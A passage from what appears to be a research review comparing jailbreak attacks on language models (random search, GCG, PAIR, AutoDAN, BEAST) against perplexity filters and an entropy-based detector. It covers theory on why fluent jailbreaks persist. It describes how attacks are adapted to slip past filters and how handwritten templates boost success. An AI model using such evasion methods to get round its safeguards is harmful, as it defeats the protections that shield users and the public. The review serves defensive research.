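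| Attack | No filter | Filter, attack not adapted | Filter, attack adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search (PRS) | 89% | 0% | 82% |
| GCG | 28% | 1% | 24% |
| AutoDAN (Liu) | 22% | 16% | 19% |
| PAIR | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | 10% | 9% | 10% |

(For unadapted GCG behind the filter, the paper prints an average of 9%, but its ten results average about 1%.)

The filter almost completely stopped random search and GCG until the attacks were adapted to it. After that, random search lost about one in twelve of its successes and GCG about one in seven. PAIR and BEAST lost none, because nearly all their prompts passed the filter without adaptation.

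Staying close to natural text lowered random search's success rate most on three models, from 82% to 63% on Llama-2-7B, from 95% to 80% on Llama-3-8B and from 95% to 81% on Llama-3.2-1B. On the other seven models, the rate fell by five percentage points or fewer. Newer models were not harder to attack. The adapted search succeeded on 96% of requests against Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 63% against Llama-2-7B.

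Boreiko and colleagues conclude that attacks that optimize tokens beat attacks designed to produce fluent text, even when both have to pass the same filter. Random search supports this, since it had the highest success rate on every model. The evidence from GCG is weaker, because at least one of the three fluent attacks did better than the adapted GCG on four of the ten models.

### A stricter threshold and a costlier filter

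Staying close to natural text lowers the attacker's success rate more when the defender is willing to reject more ordinary text. Boreiko and colleagues tested random search against Llama-2-7B on the first 50 requests, varying the filter's threshold. The search succeeded on 90% of requests without a filter, on 62% with a threshold that passes 99.9% of real text, and on roughly 25% at most with one that passes 95%. They warn that rejecting so much normal input might be unacceptable in practice. The filter could reject more than 5% of long normal prompts, because they set the thresholds on single eight-token stretches.

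The stricter threshold gave other models much less protection. Boreiko and colleagues took the prompts that random search and GCG had optimized against Llama-2-7B at each threshold and sent them to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and three large open models. On most of these models, success rates stayed high at every threshold and were well above those on Llama-2-7B itself. Success rates were lowest on Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, which they attribute to its extensive safety training. Tightening the filter hardly reduced the number of jailbreaks that transferred, which seems to count against the paper's suggestion that perplexity filters could make commercial models much safer.

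Boreiko and colleagues also adapted random search to a filter that uses Llama-2-7B's own perplexity, computed over short windows and again set to pass 99.9% of real text. The table gives results for the same 50 requests.

| Filter | Success rate | Median arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 3.4 × 10^16 |
| Word pairs | 62% | 5.2 × 10^16 |
| Llama-2-7B's windowed perplexity | 62% | 2.3 × 10^17 |

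The word-pair filter increased the computation needed by half, and the neural filter increased it almost sevenfold, because the search has to run the language model to score every candidate. At 10^14 operations per second, the search would take about 6 minutes without a filter, 9 with the word-pair filter and 39 with the neural filter. Every prompt that passed the windowed version also passed a filter on the perplexity of the whole message.

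Boreiko and colleagues argue that the neural filter creates a false sense of security because it makes attacks take more computing without making fewer of them possible. The identical success rates support this, although they come from 50 requests on one model, and the search against the neural filter was allowed fewer steps. A defender might still value the sevenfold increase, as Jain and colleagues suggested, but 39 minutes of computing would deter few attackers who want one particular answer.

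Random search succeeded where Jain and colleagues' 2023 attempt to get past a perplexity filter failed, partly because it is a stronger attack, but also because a lenient filter made its task much easier. The word-pair filter wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless instructions, while Jain and colleagues' windowed filter flagged about 9% on average. At the 95% threshold, which is closer to their setting, random search mostly failed.

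### What passes the filter

Adapting a search to the word-pair filter doesn't make its prompts readable. For random search against Llama-2-7B, the prompts' median word-pair perplexity fell from about 12 million to 36,045, just below the filter's threshold of 38,276, so the search moved towards natural text only as far as the filter required. The adapted suffix that Boreiko and colleagues print as an example has more everyday English words and fewer symbols and foreign fragments than the original, but it still makes no sense.

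The word-pair model can't detect this kind of nonsense because it scores only two tokens at a time. Every neighbouring pair in "able to the first time of day out of my own" is common, but the phrase means nothing. A neural model uses all the preceding text. Under Llama-2-7B, the adapted prompts had a median windowed perplexity of 56,338, down from 784,487 but still far above the threshold of 5,000 that Boreiko and colleagues set for the neural filter. Most of the prompts that passed the word-pair filter would therefore probably have failed the neural one.

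Boreiko and colleagues found that word-pair perplexity is normally an upper bound on Llama-2-7B's perplexity, but in the adapted prompts Llama-2-7B's perplexity is the higher of the two. Thompson and Sklar's search exploited neural perplexity in a similar way.

Because the model is a table of word-pair counts, Boreiko and colleagues could trace which pairs the attacks used. Against Llama-2-7B, unconstrained random search relied heavily on pairs that never occur in the corpus, while the adapted search seldom used them and preferred common ones. Against Llama-3.1-8B, even the unconstrained search mostly used common pairs. Boreiko and colleagues suggest that Meta may have trained this model on adversarial prompts, which would have made it more robust to gibberish. If so, the training didn't make it safer against this attack, which succeeded on 97% of requests. Against Vicuna-13B, random search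 reused the same few pairs for nearly every request, because the model was so easy to jailbreak that the search hardly had to explore.

They also checked which part of the corpus the pairs came from. In the adapted GCG's successful prompts against Llama-2-7B, a much larger share of pairs was typical of Reddit than in the corpus, and a much smaller share came from code. The adapted random search stayed close to the corpus's mixture. On most of the other models they tested, both attacks drew on pairs from code. These pairs occur in the corpus but are rare in chat, which suggests that the attacks exploit how broadly the filter defines natural text. A filter built only from chat messages might exclude them, but it would also block users who paste in code.

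The filter's false positives mainly affect people who write in languages other than English. Boreiko and colleagues translated the 300 requests into twelve languages, without adding an attack, and recorded how many the filter rejected. The requests are harmful, but the filter responds only to their wording, so the results also indicate how often it would reject harmless messages. It rejected 68.7% of the requests in Finnish, 60.3% in Hungarian, 52.3% in Polish and 51.7% in Czech, compared with 0.3% in English. Rejection rates were between 26% and 38% for French, German and Spanish, 17.3% for Turkish, and at most 1% for Russian, Japanese, Korean and Chinese.

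The rejection rates match the languages' scripts better than the complexity of their word forms, which is how the paper sorts them. All eight languages with high rejection rates use the Latin alphabet, and the four with low rates don't. Russian has complex word forms, but the filter rejected almost no Russian. A likely reason is that a tokenizer designed mainly for English splits other scripts into very small pieces that follow one another predictably. If that is right, a single threshold is far too strict for Finnish and almost meaningless for Chinese, and the 99.9% figure holds only for text like that in the corpus.

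### The handwritten template in random search

Part of random search's high success rate comes from a template that Andriushchenko and colleagues refined by hand on GPT-3.5. The template sets rules for the answer and prescribes its layout. It stays the same for every request, and only the suffix comes from the search. The researchers tested the template with and without the search on 50 requests and counted only answers that GPT-4 gave the highest score of 10.

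| Target | Template alone | Template and search |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 98% | 100% |
| Gemma-7B | 20% | 100% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28% | 96% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 100% |

On Vicuna-13B, the handwritten jailbreak template accounts for most of random search's success, since the search was almost unnecessary. On the two Llama models, the template never worked without a suffix. With one, it still worked on only half of the requests against Llama-2-7B until the researchers started each search from a suffix that had worked on an easier request.

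The suffix also seems to depend on the template. In Boreiko and colleagues' tests against Llama-3-8B, GCG, which optimizes a suffix without a template, succeeded on 9% of requests, while random search with a template succeeded on 95%. But the two methods also differ in objective and budget, and the paper doesn't report random search without its template, so we don't know how much the template contributed to random search's success.

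On two other targets, rewriting the template by hand raised the success rate more than the search did. R2D2, a model from *HarmBench*, was trained specifically to withstand GCG. The usual template succeeded on 8% of requests against it, and adding the search raised this only to 12%. A different template, built around an example of the wanted behaviour, succeeded on 90% without any search. GPT-4o refused every request in the usual template, but a version customized for it succeeded on 72%, and adding the search raised this to 100%.

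A random-search prompt therefore combines a long, human-written passage with a short string of gibberish. The passage is readable, though its rules about how to answer would look odd to anyone who saw them.

The template also affects the measured compute. Boreiko and colleagues count every arithmetic operation, including those of attacker models and judges, but not the human work of designing templates. They acknowledge that this leaves out part of the work behind both random search and AutoDAN (Liu), and they expect developers to patch newer models against ready-made templates.

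### Why PAIR scored 19% here and 88% in its own paper

Attacks that use a language model did badly in this comparison, although the papers that introduced them report high success rates. The table compares Boreiko and colleagues' success rates without a filter with other published results for the same attack and target.

| Attack and target | Boreiko and colleagues | Other result | Source of the other result |
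|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR on Vicuna-13B | 19% | 88% | Chao and colleagues |
| PAIR on Llama-2-7B | 4% | 4% | Chao and colleagues |
| GCG on Llama-2-7B | 36% | 2% | Chao and colleagues |
| GCG on Llama-2-7B | 36% | 32% | *HarmBench* |
| Random search on Llama-2-7B | 82% | 100% | Andriushchenko and colleagues |
| Random search on Gemma-7B | 46% | 100% | Andriushchenko and colleagues |

Much of the apparent conflict comes from the choice of models. PAIR almost always failed on Llama-2 in its own paper too. Six of Boreiko and colleagues' ten targets are Llama models, and PAIR averaged about 5% success on those and about 27% on the other four. AutoDAN (Liu) averaged about 3% on the Llama models and 53% on the rest. *HarmBench*, which compares 18 attacks on 33 models, also found that success rates vary little within a model family but greatly between families, so an average over ten models depends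 heavily on which families are included.

PAIR's results on Vicuna-13B differ between the two studies, even though both used Mixtral as the attacker's model. One difference between the studies is the system prompt. Chao and colleagues kept each target's default, while Boreiko and colleagues gave every model the cautious prompt from Llama-2. Results on Gemma-7B suggest that the system prompt matters a lot. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked Gemma without one and succeeded on every request. Boreiko and colleagues found that Gemma often began with the token the search was targeting and then immediately refused, but only when it had the cautious prompt.

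The stopping rules also differ. In Boreiko and colleagues' version, PAIR stopped as soon as Mixtral, the judge during the search, scored an answer 5 on a scale that normally runs from 1 to 10. *HarmBench*'s judge then decided whether the answer counted. If Mixtral's scoring was more lenient, PAIR would often have stopped with attempts left, on an answer that later counted as a failure. In Chao and colleagues' experiments, Llama Guard both stopped the search and scored the result, which avoids this problem but means that its false positives were reported as jailbreaks. The 19% rate may therefore be too low and the 88% rate too high, apart from any effect of the system prompt.

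*HarmBench*'s judge may not treat the attacks equally either. Two of the researchers on Boreiko and colleagues' team labelled 2,000 answers without knowing which attack or model had produced them. Compared with their labels, the judge missed 18% of the jailbreaks and wrongly accepted 4% of the other answers. If a share α of the answers to an attack are real jailbreaks, a judge with these error rates will on average report

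α × 0.82 + (1 − α) × 0.04

This can't exceed 82%, even if every answer is a jailbreak. But the judge reported 96% for random search on Llama-2-13B and 98% on Vicuna-13B, two of the four models in the labelled set. So its error rates must differ between random search and the other attacks. Nguyen and colleagues point out that such differences can change how attacks rank, and Chouldechova and colleagues make the same objection to comparisons that rely on a single judge.

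The direction of this bias is uncertain. The template makes models answer in numbered steps, which may make real jailbreaks easy to recognize. If so, the judge missed more than 18% of the jailbreaks from some of the other attacks, and their measured success rates are too low. The template could also lead the judge to count failed attacks as jailbreaks. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave the top score to answers from Claude 2.1 that only copied the template's empty steps. They saw this often only with Claude 2.1, and on ten other models, four different judges all gave their strongest attacks success rates between 86% and 100%. Random search's high rates are therefore probably mostly real, though the size of its lead over the other attacks is less certain than the lead itself.

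These problems have little effect on the comparison of each attack with its own adapted version, because the model, judge, requests and template stay the same. The finding that attackers lose little by passing the lenient filter is therefore more reliable than the ranking of the five attacks. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier work in which the system prompt, the attacker's model and the attack budget each substantially changed success rates. It adds that variants of a single attack also differ, and recommends reporting the whole range of results.

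The attacks in this study had very different budgets. PAIR could try at most 60 prompts per request, compared with 90 in its own paper, while GCG could test about 256,000 candidates and random search could take 100,000 steps. Each attack also had its own stopping rule, so those that needed less computing never used as much as the others. A larger budget would probably help fluent attacks on some targets, since ReG-QA, which the comparison doesn't include, relied on a great many questions per request. Beetham and colleagues' results with plain sampling suggest that more attempts may achieve little on Llama-2-7B.

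## Does theory say that fluent jailbreaks must exist?

Attacks can prove that fluent jailbreaks exist for the models they succeed against, but a mathematical argument could also cover models that nobody has attacked. Three papers make such an argument, and all conclude that jailbreaks survive safety training. They differ on whether the jailbreak has to be natural text, how long it may be and whether anyone could find it.

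### A mixture of good and bad text

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat the text a model produces as a mixture of two sources:

P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊

P₋ writes badly behaved sentences and P₊ writes well-behaved ones. The weight α is the share of the bad source before the model has read a prompt, and safety training makes it small. A prompt s changes the weights by Bayes' rule:

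odds of P₋ after s = α / (1 − α) × P₋(s) / P₊(s)

Suppose a model has learned from both polite and rude restaurant reviews, and training has cut the weight of the rude source to one in a million. If each rude sentence in the prompt is 100 times as probable under the rude source as under the polite one, three such sentences make the two sources equally likely. A fourth makes the rude source 100 times as likely as the polite one, and the model will almost certainly continue rudely.

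The theorem needs more than a nonzero α. P₋ must behave badly after every possible prompt. Each further sentence drawn from P₋ must also favour P₋ over P₊ by an average log ratio of at least β, however long the prompt already is. Some prompt then makes the model's next sentence nearly as badly behaved as one from P₋, and its length in sentences is at most

(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

where ε is the permitted shortfall. Because the length depends on the logarithm of α, making the bad source a thousand times rarer adds only 6.9/β sentences. Wolf and colleagues estimated log 1/α at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20 for Llama models and traits such as agreeableness. With ε at 0.1, the extremes of those ranges give prompts of about one to seven sentences. A defender who samples 100 answers and releases the best-behaved one adds log 100 / β, which is less than one sentence.

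In practice nobody can separate P₋ from the rest of a model, so Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Llama-2-13B-Chat to display a trait and fed the copy's sentences to the original model. The original took on the trait after about three sentences, and a standard system prompt delayed this by about one sentence. A second theorem covers most prompts drawn from P₋, not just one. With the values they measured for agreeableness, prompts of more than five sentences would work at least 90% of the time. An attacker who can build a good imitation of P₋ can therefore find such prompts by sampling.

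These prompts are also probable text, provided that P₋ generates ordinary prose. Because the mixture gives P(s) ≥ α P₋(s), the model's log probability for a prompt is at most log 1/α lower than P₋'s. If log 1/α is 30 and the prompt has 100 tokens, the average negative log probability per token is at most 0.3 higher than under P₋, so the perplexity is at most 1.35 times as high. A filter that scores the whole prompt would rarely catch that. A windowed filter might, because a ten-token window's perplexity would be about 20 times as high if the whole difference fell within it.

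The prompts may be unusual, since few users open a conversation with several sentences in the voice of a bad source. They also may not elicit an answer to a specific harmful request, because the theorem concerns the behaviour of the next sentence, which can be rude without answering the request. To cover jailbreaks, P₋ would have to be a source that answers the request, but the estimates of α and β come from personality traits and political opinions.

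Wolf and colleagues summarize their result too broadly when they say that a prompt can trigger any behaviour with a nonzero probability. Suppose a model writes a rude sentence 1% of the time and always follows it with an apology. A prompt full of rude sentences would only produce apologies, because the model contains no source that stays rude. Safety training that teaches a model to recover from a bad start would move it towards this case. Thompson and Sklar encountered something similar when models opened by agreeing and refused in the next sentence.

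Safety training could also make the problem worse. Wolf and colleagues measured a β about five times as high for the safety-trained model as for the pretrained one. They conjecture that this training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to tell apart from good behaviour, so each sentence of the prompt shifts the odds further.

### A short distance from safe to harmful

Su and colleagues fix the concept that a prompt asks about and list the n answers a model might give, some harmful and some safe, without assuming a separate bad source. A model's response to a query is a list of n probabilities that sum to one, which they treat as a point in space. The query jailbreaks the model if the total probability of the harmful answers is at least τ, a small threshold. They assume that an attacker can move the point a distance ε towards the harmful region by rewording the query.

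In a space with many dimensions, a region that takes up a moderate share of the volume lies close to nearly every point, so a small ε can be enough. For a model drawn at random from those that training might produce, the probability that the attacker succeeds is at least

1 − γ × (1 − Φ(a + ε√(n − 1))), with a ≈ (h − 1 − (n − 1)τ) / √((n − 1)τ(1 − τ))

where h is the number of harmful answers and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The factor γ measures how densely training packs models into the part of the safe region that the attacker can't reach, relative to spreading them evenly over all points.

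Suppose there are 1,001 possible answers, 90 of them harmful, and τ is 0.1. If we treat the approximation as exact, a is −1.16. If training spread models evenly, γ would be 1, and the bound would be 12% for an attacker who can't move the point and 66% for one who can move it by 0.05.

However, the bound drops below zero once γ reaches 3 and then guarantees nothing. With more harmful answers, the bound would stay above zero for larger γ, but γ can be enormous in a thousand dimensions. If training confined models to a region half as wide in every dimension, they would be 2^1000 times as dense there as under an even spread. Su and colleagues accept that the theorem fails if training concentrates models in an extremely safe area. Whether real training does this is an empirical question.

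The jailbreak guaranteed by Su and colleagues' theorem need not be natural text. They allow any query that a person can understand, including the question about James Bond followed by random symbols, so the theorem would hold even if every jailbreak contained gibberish. It sets no limit on the jailbreak's length. It also can't show that attackers will find one, because it assumes that they can find queries that move the output.

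Su and colleagues give a more useful explanation of why harmful answers survive training. The usual objective rewards good answers and penalizes the model for departing from its earlier version. An answer that the earlier version gave with some probability can therefore become very rare but never disappears. Su and colleagues changed the penalty for harmful prompts so that it compares the model's answers with those the earlier version gives to a safer wording of the prompt. The average success rate over ten attacks and the plain request from *HarmBench* fell from 42.0% to 37.0%. Success rates for the two fluent attacks fell from 52.5% to 48.5% for PAIR and from 54% to 51% for TAP, so both still worked on about half of the requests.

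### Choosing the best of many samples

The third result, from Beetham and colleagues, comes from the paper that introduced LIAR, the attack that samples suffixes from GPT-2. They compare an attacker who keeps the best of N samples with an ideal attacker and prove that

gap ≤ KL(ideal attacker, sampling model) / (N − 1)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is large when the ideal attacker uses prompts that the sampling model rarely writes. The gap shrinks to zero as N grows, which the paper describes as provably approaching an optimal jailbreak.

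The proof replaces each prompt's score with the logarithm of its percentile rank among the prompts that the sampling model writes, so the gap in this formula is not a difference in success rates. Suppose the ideal attacker always uses one suffix that the model writes once in a million samples. The divergence is ln 1,000,000, or 13.8, so the bound for 100 samples is 0.14. The best of the 100 samples therefore typically ranks at about the 87th percentile or higher. But if the one-in-a-million suffix is the only one that works, 100 samples will almost never include it, so even the best sample will almost always fail to jailbreak the model.

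The prompts stay natural by the standard of the sampling model. An attacker can only select a string that the model has written, so selection makes no string more than N times as probable as it was before. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) studied the same procedure as a way to improve a model's answers, and found that best-of-N comes close to the best possible trade-off between reward and distance from the original model. If this also holds for prompts, few methods could raise the success rate as much while staying as close to ordinary model-written text. Length is not a problem either, since the suffixes in Beetham and colleagues' main experiments had at most 30 tokens. The attacker can carry out the search, but the bound doesn't determine how many samples it will need.

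Beetham and colleagues also define a "safety net", which compares an ideally unsafe model with the most unsafe model that further training could produce from the safe one. They estimate an upper bound on its size and report that models with higher estimates tend to be harder to jailbreak. An upper bound can establish that the safety net is small but not that it is large, and Pythia-7B had a fairly high estimate despite being among the easiest models to jailbreak. The result concerns retrained models, so it doesn't establish that any particular prompt exists.

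### Natural prompts against a detector

A simpler argument starts from quantities that researchers can measure. Take one harmful request and a fixed way of producing natural prompts for it, such as sampling from a stated language model. Let p be the share of these prompts that succeed, and let f be the share of the same prompts that a detector flags. The detector can't flag more successful prompts than it flags prompts in total, so

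share that succeed and pass ≥ p − f

Whenever p is greater than f, at least one natural prompt jailbreaks the model and passes the detector. By the earlier formula for repeated tries, an attacker who draws N prompts independently succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. The risk of detection has a limit too:

chance that the detector flags any of the N prompts ≤ N × f

If one natural prompt in a hundred works, 300 samples contain a success about 95% of the time. If the detector flags one natural prompt in 10,000, the chance that it flags any of the 300 is at most 3%. The attacker therefore gets a working prompt with no flags at least 92% of the time. The chance that the chosen prompt is flagged is also at most 3%, however the attacker picks it from the samples.

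This result needs no mixture or geometry, but it depends on f, the share of natural prompts *for the harmful request* that the detector flags. Defenders usually report the false positive rate on harmless traffic instead, and the two can differ enormously. In the earlier example, a developer trains a model never to reveal how novels end. If one harmless message in 10,000 discusses the ending of a novel, a detector that flags every such message has a false positive rate of 0.01%. It also flags every natural prompt that asks for an ending, so f is 100% and the attacker fails. The false positives are messages from readers who want to discuss an ending they already know.

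In general, if no prompt is more than k times as common among natural prompts for the request as it is in harmless traffic, f is at most k times the false positive rate. In the example of the novels, k is 10,000, so the limit is too high to be useful. The argument is therefore strong against detectors that respond to style but weak against those that respond to subject matter. A perplexity filter responds mostly to style. For example, Boreiko and colleagues' word-pair filter barely reduced PAIR's success rate, as one would expect if f were about as low as the filter's false positive rate.

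*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) also covers detectors that analyze a prompt's content. It proves that, for any model and any sufficiently varied source of ordinary prompts, one can construct a modified model and a source of adversarial prompts that draw harmful answers from it. The attacker can generate these prompts efficiently, and no filter that uses far less computation than the model can tell them from the ordinary ones. If the ordinary prompts are natural text, the jailbreaks will therefore look natural to every such filter. Because the theorem concerns a model built to have this weakness, it rules out a fast filter that protects every possible model but leaves open whether one could protect a particular chatbot.

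The value of p is also uncertain. A few percent of Addepalli and colleagues' natural questions jailbroke 2024 models, so 1% is a reasonable figure for those models, though errors by the judge may have inflated that share. For a better-trained model, p could be far lower without being zero. At p = 10^−30, the earlier count of natural strings would still include billions of jailbreaks, but an attacker sampling at random would need about 10^30 attempts to find one, so in practice only a guided search could succeed.

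The formula for N samples also applies to each request separately. If p is 2% for half of the requests and zero for the rest, the average is 1%, but 300 samples per request succeed on only about half of the requests, not the 95% that the average would suggest. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, measured how much success per attempt varies across harmful requests on five open models. Most of the attempts added random noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt, so they weren't natural text. Biroli set the noise to give a median success rate of 1% to 5%, so the spread is more informative than the median. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the fitted success rate per attempt is about 1.2% for the median request, 0.2% for a request one standard deviation harder, and 7% for one a standard deviation easier. After 300 attempts, the formula gives about 97% for the median request and 47%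 for the harder one.

### Errors on and off the data manifold

Researchers had a similar dispute about adversarial examples, which are images altered to make a classifier misclassify them. One explanation was that these images leave the *data manifold*, the thin set of images that the real world produces. For instance, the background of a scanned digit is always black, so a digit with faint speckles in the background lies off the manifold. If all adversarial examples were like this, a system that recognized off-manifold images could stop them.

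Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, tested this on handwritten characters, clothing, faces and a synthetic set of letters whose manifold they knew exactly. Ordinary attacks left the manifold. The closest point on it to an altered letter was almost always the original letter, so the attack had moved nearly perpendicular to it. They then restricted the search to the manifold by using a generative model that turns a few numbers into an image and searching over those numbers instead of the pixels. This also produced errors, with changes that made sense to a person, such as an 8 without its tail or a pullover without its collar, but these errors were significantly harder to find.

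Stutz and colleagues concluded that on-manifold errors are ordinary mistakes on inputs the classifier should handle, and that training on them improves accuracy on normal images. They counted an image as an on-manifold error only if its true label remained the most probable.

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, used a task where the data manifold is known exactly. The data were points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and a network had to tell which sphere each point was on. After training on 50 million points, the network made no errors on 20 million random test points. A search that never left the spheres still found errors. The average distance from a random point to the nearest error was 0.18, while the closest two among 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

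Gilmer and colleagues proved that this closeness follows from the geometry. If a classifier has error rate μ on a sphere in n dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

For n = 500, an error rate of 1% gives a distance of 0.10, and a rate of one in ten million gives 0.23, so making errors 100,000 times rarer only about doubles the distance. But the theorem applies only if some errors remain. In Gilmer and colleagues' own experiment, a simpler network with unlimited training data learned the task perfectly. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that classifies nearly every point correctly, even under attack, after a modest amount of training. Both results show that the geometry does not force a classifier to make on-manifold errors.

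Much of this carries over to jailbreaks. GCG, like an ordinary image attack, leaves natural data because nothing in its objective keeps it there, and searches constrained to natural text have a harder task. A fluent jailbreak resembles an on-manifold error, since it is a natural prompt that the model should have refused. The obvious defense is therefore better training rather than a detector of unnatural inputs. The spheres result also supports the earlier point that a large random test can miss errors that a search finds.

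The distances in Gilmer and colleagues' theorem don't carry over to prompts, because the theorem describes points spread evenly over a sphere, and nobody has shown that prompts are arranged in a comparable way. Image attackers also have to stay close to a given picture, while a jailbreak may use any wording that still asks for the same thing. This gives the attacker more options, but then it is harder to check that the request is the same. A person can usually see whether an altered 8 is still an 8. It is much less clear whether one of ReG-QA's questions still asks for what the original request did, and the answer counts as an error only if it does.

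A classifier must also choose one of its labels, while a chatbot can refuse. A model that refused every prompt would have p = 0 and no jailbreaks. Su and colleagues exclude such a model by assuming that safety training doesn't leave it with one stock response, and Wolf and colleagues by assuming a source that behaves badly after every prompt. Developers won't ship a model like this because it would also refuse harmless prompts. How close they can get to p = 0 depends on how well the model separates harmful requests from harmless ones on the same subject, and none of these theorems quantifies that separation.

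## Are fluent jailbreaks still unusual in some other way?

The argument from p and f applies to an attacker who samples natural prompts and keeps one that works. Methods such as AutoDAN (Zhu) and BEAST instead choose each token of the suffix to make compliance more likely. This may leave detectable patterns in the prompt even when its average perplexity is ordinary.

### Uncertainty that builds up along a prompt

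Alshaalan and Rodrigues measure how uncertain a model is at each point in a prompt, before the next token arrives. The measure is the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, summed over every token v in the vocabulary:

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

If a model gives four continuations equal probability, H is 1.39. If it gives one of them a probability of 0.97 and the other three 0.01 each, H is 0.17. Entropy differs from surprise, which is −log p for the token that comes next. Perplexity averages surprise. After "once upon a", entropy is low whatever the next word is, but surprise is high if that word is "bicycle".

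The detector takes its baseline from the system prompt, which stays the same from one user to the next. It computes the median entropy over the system prompt and the typical deviation from that median, then expresses the entropy at each token of the user's message as a number Z of typical deviations above or below the median. A running total adds these up:

W = max(0, previous W + Z)

The detector raises an alarm when the running total W reaches a threshold. Suppose a suffix raises the entropy by half a deviation at each of its 20 tokens. W climbs to 10, but a windowed filter that requires an average rise of one deviation never triggers, because no window averages more than 0.5. A single uncertain token raises W only briefly, since tokens below the median soon bring it back to zero.

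The benchmark contains 1,012 attack prompts, each a harmful request followed by an optimized suffix. AdvPrompter supplied 312 of the suffixes, BEAST 100, and GCG, AutoDAN (Zhu) and AutoDAN (Liu) 200 each. For comparison, Alshaalan and Rodrigues took 1,012 harmless prompts, half from a multilingual collection of questions and half from a collection of instructions. They chose harmless prompts with a perplexity distribution similar to that of the AutoDAN (Zhu), AdvPrompter and BEAST prompts.

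They report two scores. F1 is like the F2 score that Alon and Kamfonas used, but it counts missed attacks and false alarms equally. With C attacks caught, M missed and H harmless prompts flagged,

F1 = 2C / (2C + M + H)

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Whole-prompt perplexity had an AUROC between 0.46 and 0.51 and an F1 of 0.67 on every model, the same F1 as a filter that flags everything. It fails here because the researchers matched the two groups on perplexity, so the result is little evidence of how it would perform on real traffic. The table compares the new detector with the best of five window lengths for each model.

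| Model | Windowed perplexity, F1 | Accumulated entropy, F1 | Windowed perplexity, AUROC | Accumulated entropy, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

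The detector is clearly better on the two Llama models. On the other four, its lead in F1 is smaller than the standard deviation of its score across the five parts of the data used to test it.

Much of the gain comes from accumulating scores across tokens. On Llama-2-7B, Alshaalan and Rodrigues also accumulated surprise instead of entropy, which did better, with an F1 of 0.87 and an AUROC of 0.92. Scoring each prompt by its single highest token gave an F1 of only 0.73 for surprise and 0.70 for entropy. They kept entropy for the rest of the paper because the system prompt gives it a natural baseline. The result for surprise comes from one model, but it suggests that the information a perplexity filter already computes is enough to catch many fluent suffixes. An attack prompt can have the same average surprise as a harmless prompt because a plain request offsets a suffix that is slightly surprising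 throughout.

Prompt length may explain part of the result. The researchers matched the two groups on perplexity but not on length. Half of the harmless prompts are single questions, while every attack is a full request plus a suffix. A running total that cannot fall below zero tends to reach higher peaks on longer prompts by chance alone. If the fluctuations were independent, a prompt four times as long would peak about twice as high. The paper doesn't separate this effect from a real change at the start of the suffix.

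### What the detector catches

Going by the scores for Llama-2-7B, the detector caught about 850 of the 1,012 attacks and flagged about 220 of the 1,012 harmless prompts, a false positive rate of about 22%. The best windowed filter caught about 840 attacks but flagged about 425 harmless prompts. On a separate set of 724 attacks and 790 harmless prompts, the detector caught 84% of the attacks at a false positive rate of 29%, compared with 82% and 37% for a windowed filter. These false positive rates are too high for either to block prompts by itself in a real service.

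Alshaalan and Rodrigues therefore propose using the detector to decide which prompts to send to Llama Guard, the safety classifier. On a stream of 17,297 prompts, 4% of them attacks, this avoided 42% of the calls to the first version of Llama Guard. The combined F1 was 0.82, versus 0.81 for Llama Guard alone. They chose harmless prompts with unusually high perplexity for this stream, so the share of calls avoided on ordinary traffic could differ.

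A fifth of the attacks are GCG suffixes, which are gibberish that older filters already catch. The paper has no table of results by attack family, but we can tell from the overall results that the detector must have caught at least about 650 of the other 812 prompts on Llama-2-7B, or 80%, even if it caught all 200 GCG prompts. In plots, the running total rises fast after a GCG suffix begins, but more slowly and with more variation between prompts for AutoDAN (Zhu) and AdvPrompter.

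The appendix also reports a harder test, in which the researchers chose the threshold without one attack family and then tested the detector on that family. In its standard setting, the detector no longer led, with an average F1 of 0.47 when all five families were included, compared with 0.48 for windowed perplexity. (These scores are lower than those in the table partly because a single family contains far fewer attacks than there are harmless prompts.) In a more sensitive setting, the detector led slightly, 0.51 to 0.48. A defender facing a new kind of fluent attack could therefore expect the detector to do little better than a windowed filter.

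None of the attacks tried to evade the detector, and the paper notes the risk that an attacker could look for suffixes that raise entropy less. Attacks limited in this way might succeed less often. AutoDAN (Zhu) changes the text mainly where several next tokens are plausible, which is where entropy is high, so avoiding those places would leave it fewer useful choices. The size of this effect is unknown, and random search's recovery against Boreiko and colleagues' filter shows that results against unadapted attacks are a poor guide to results against adapted ones. Other detectors, including the one in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026), use a model's internal activations instead of its token probabilities.

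### The most surprising stretch

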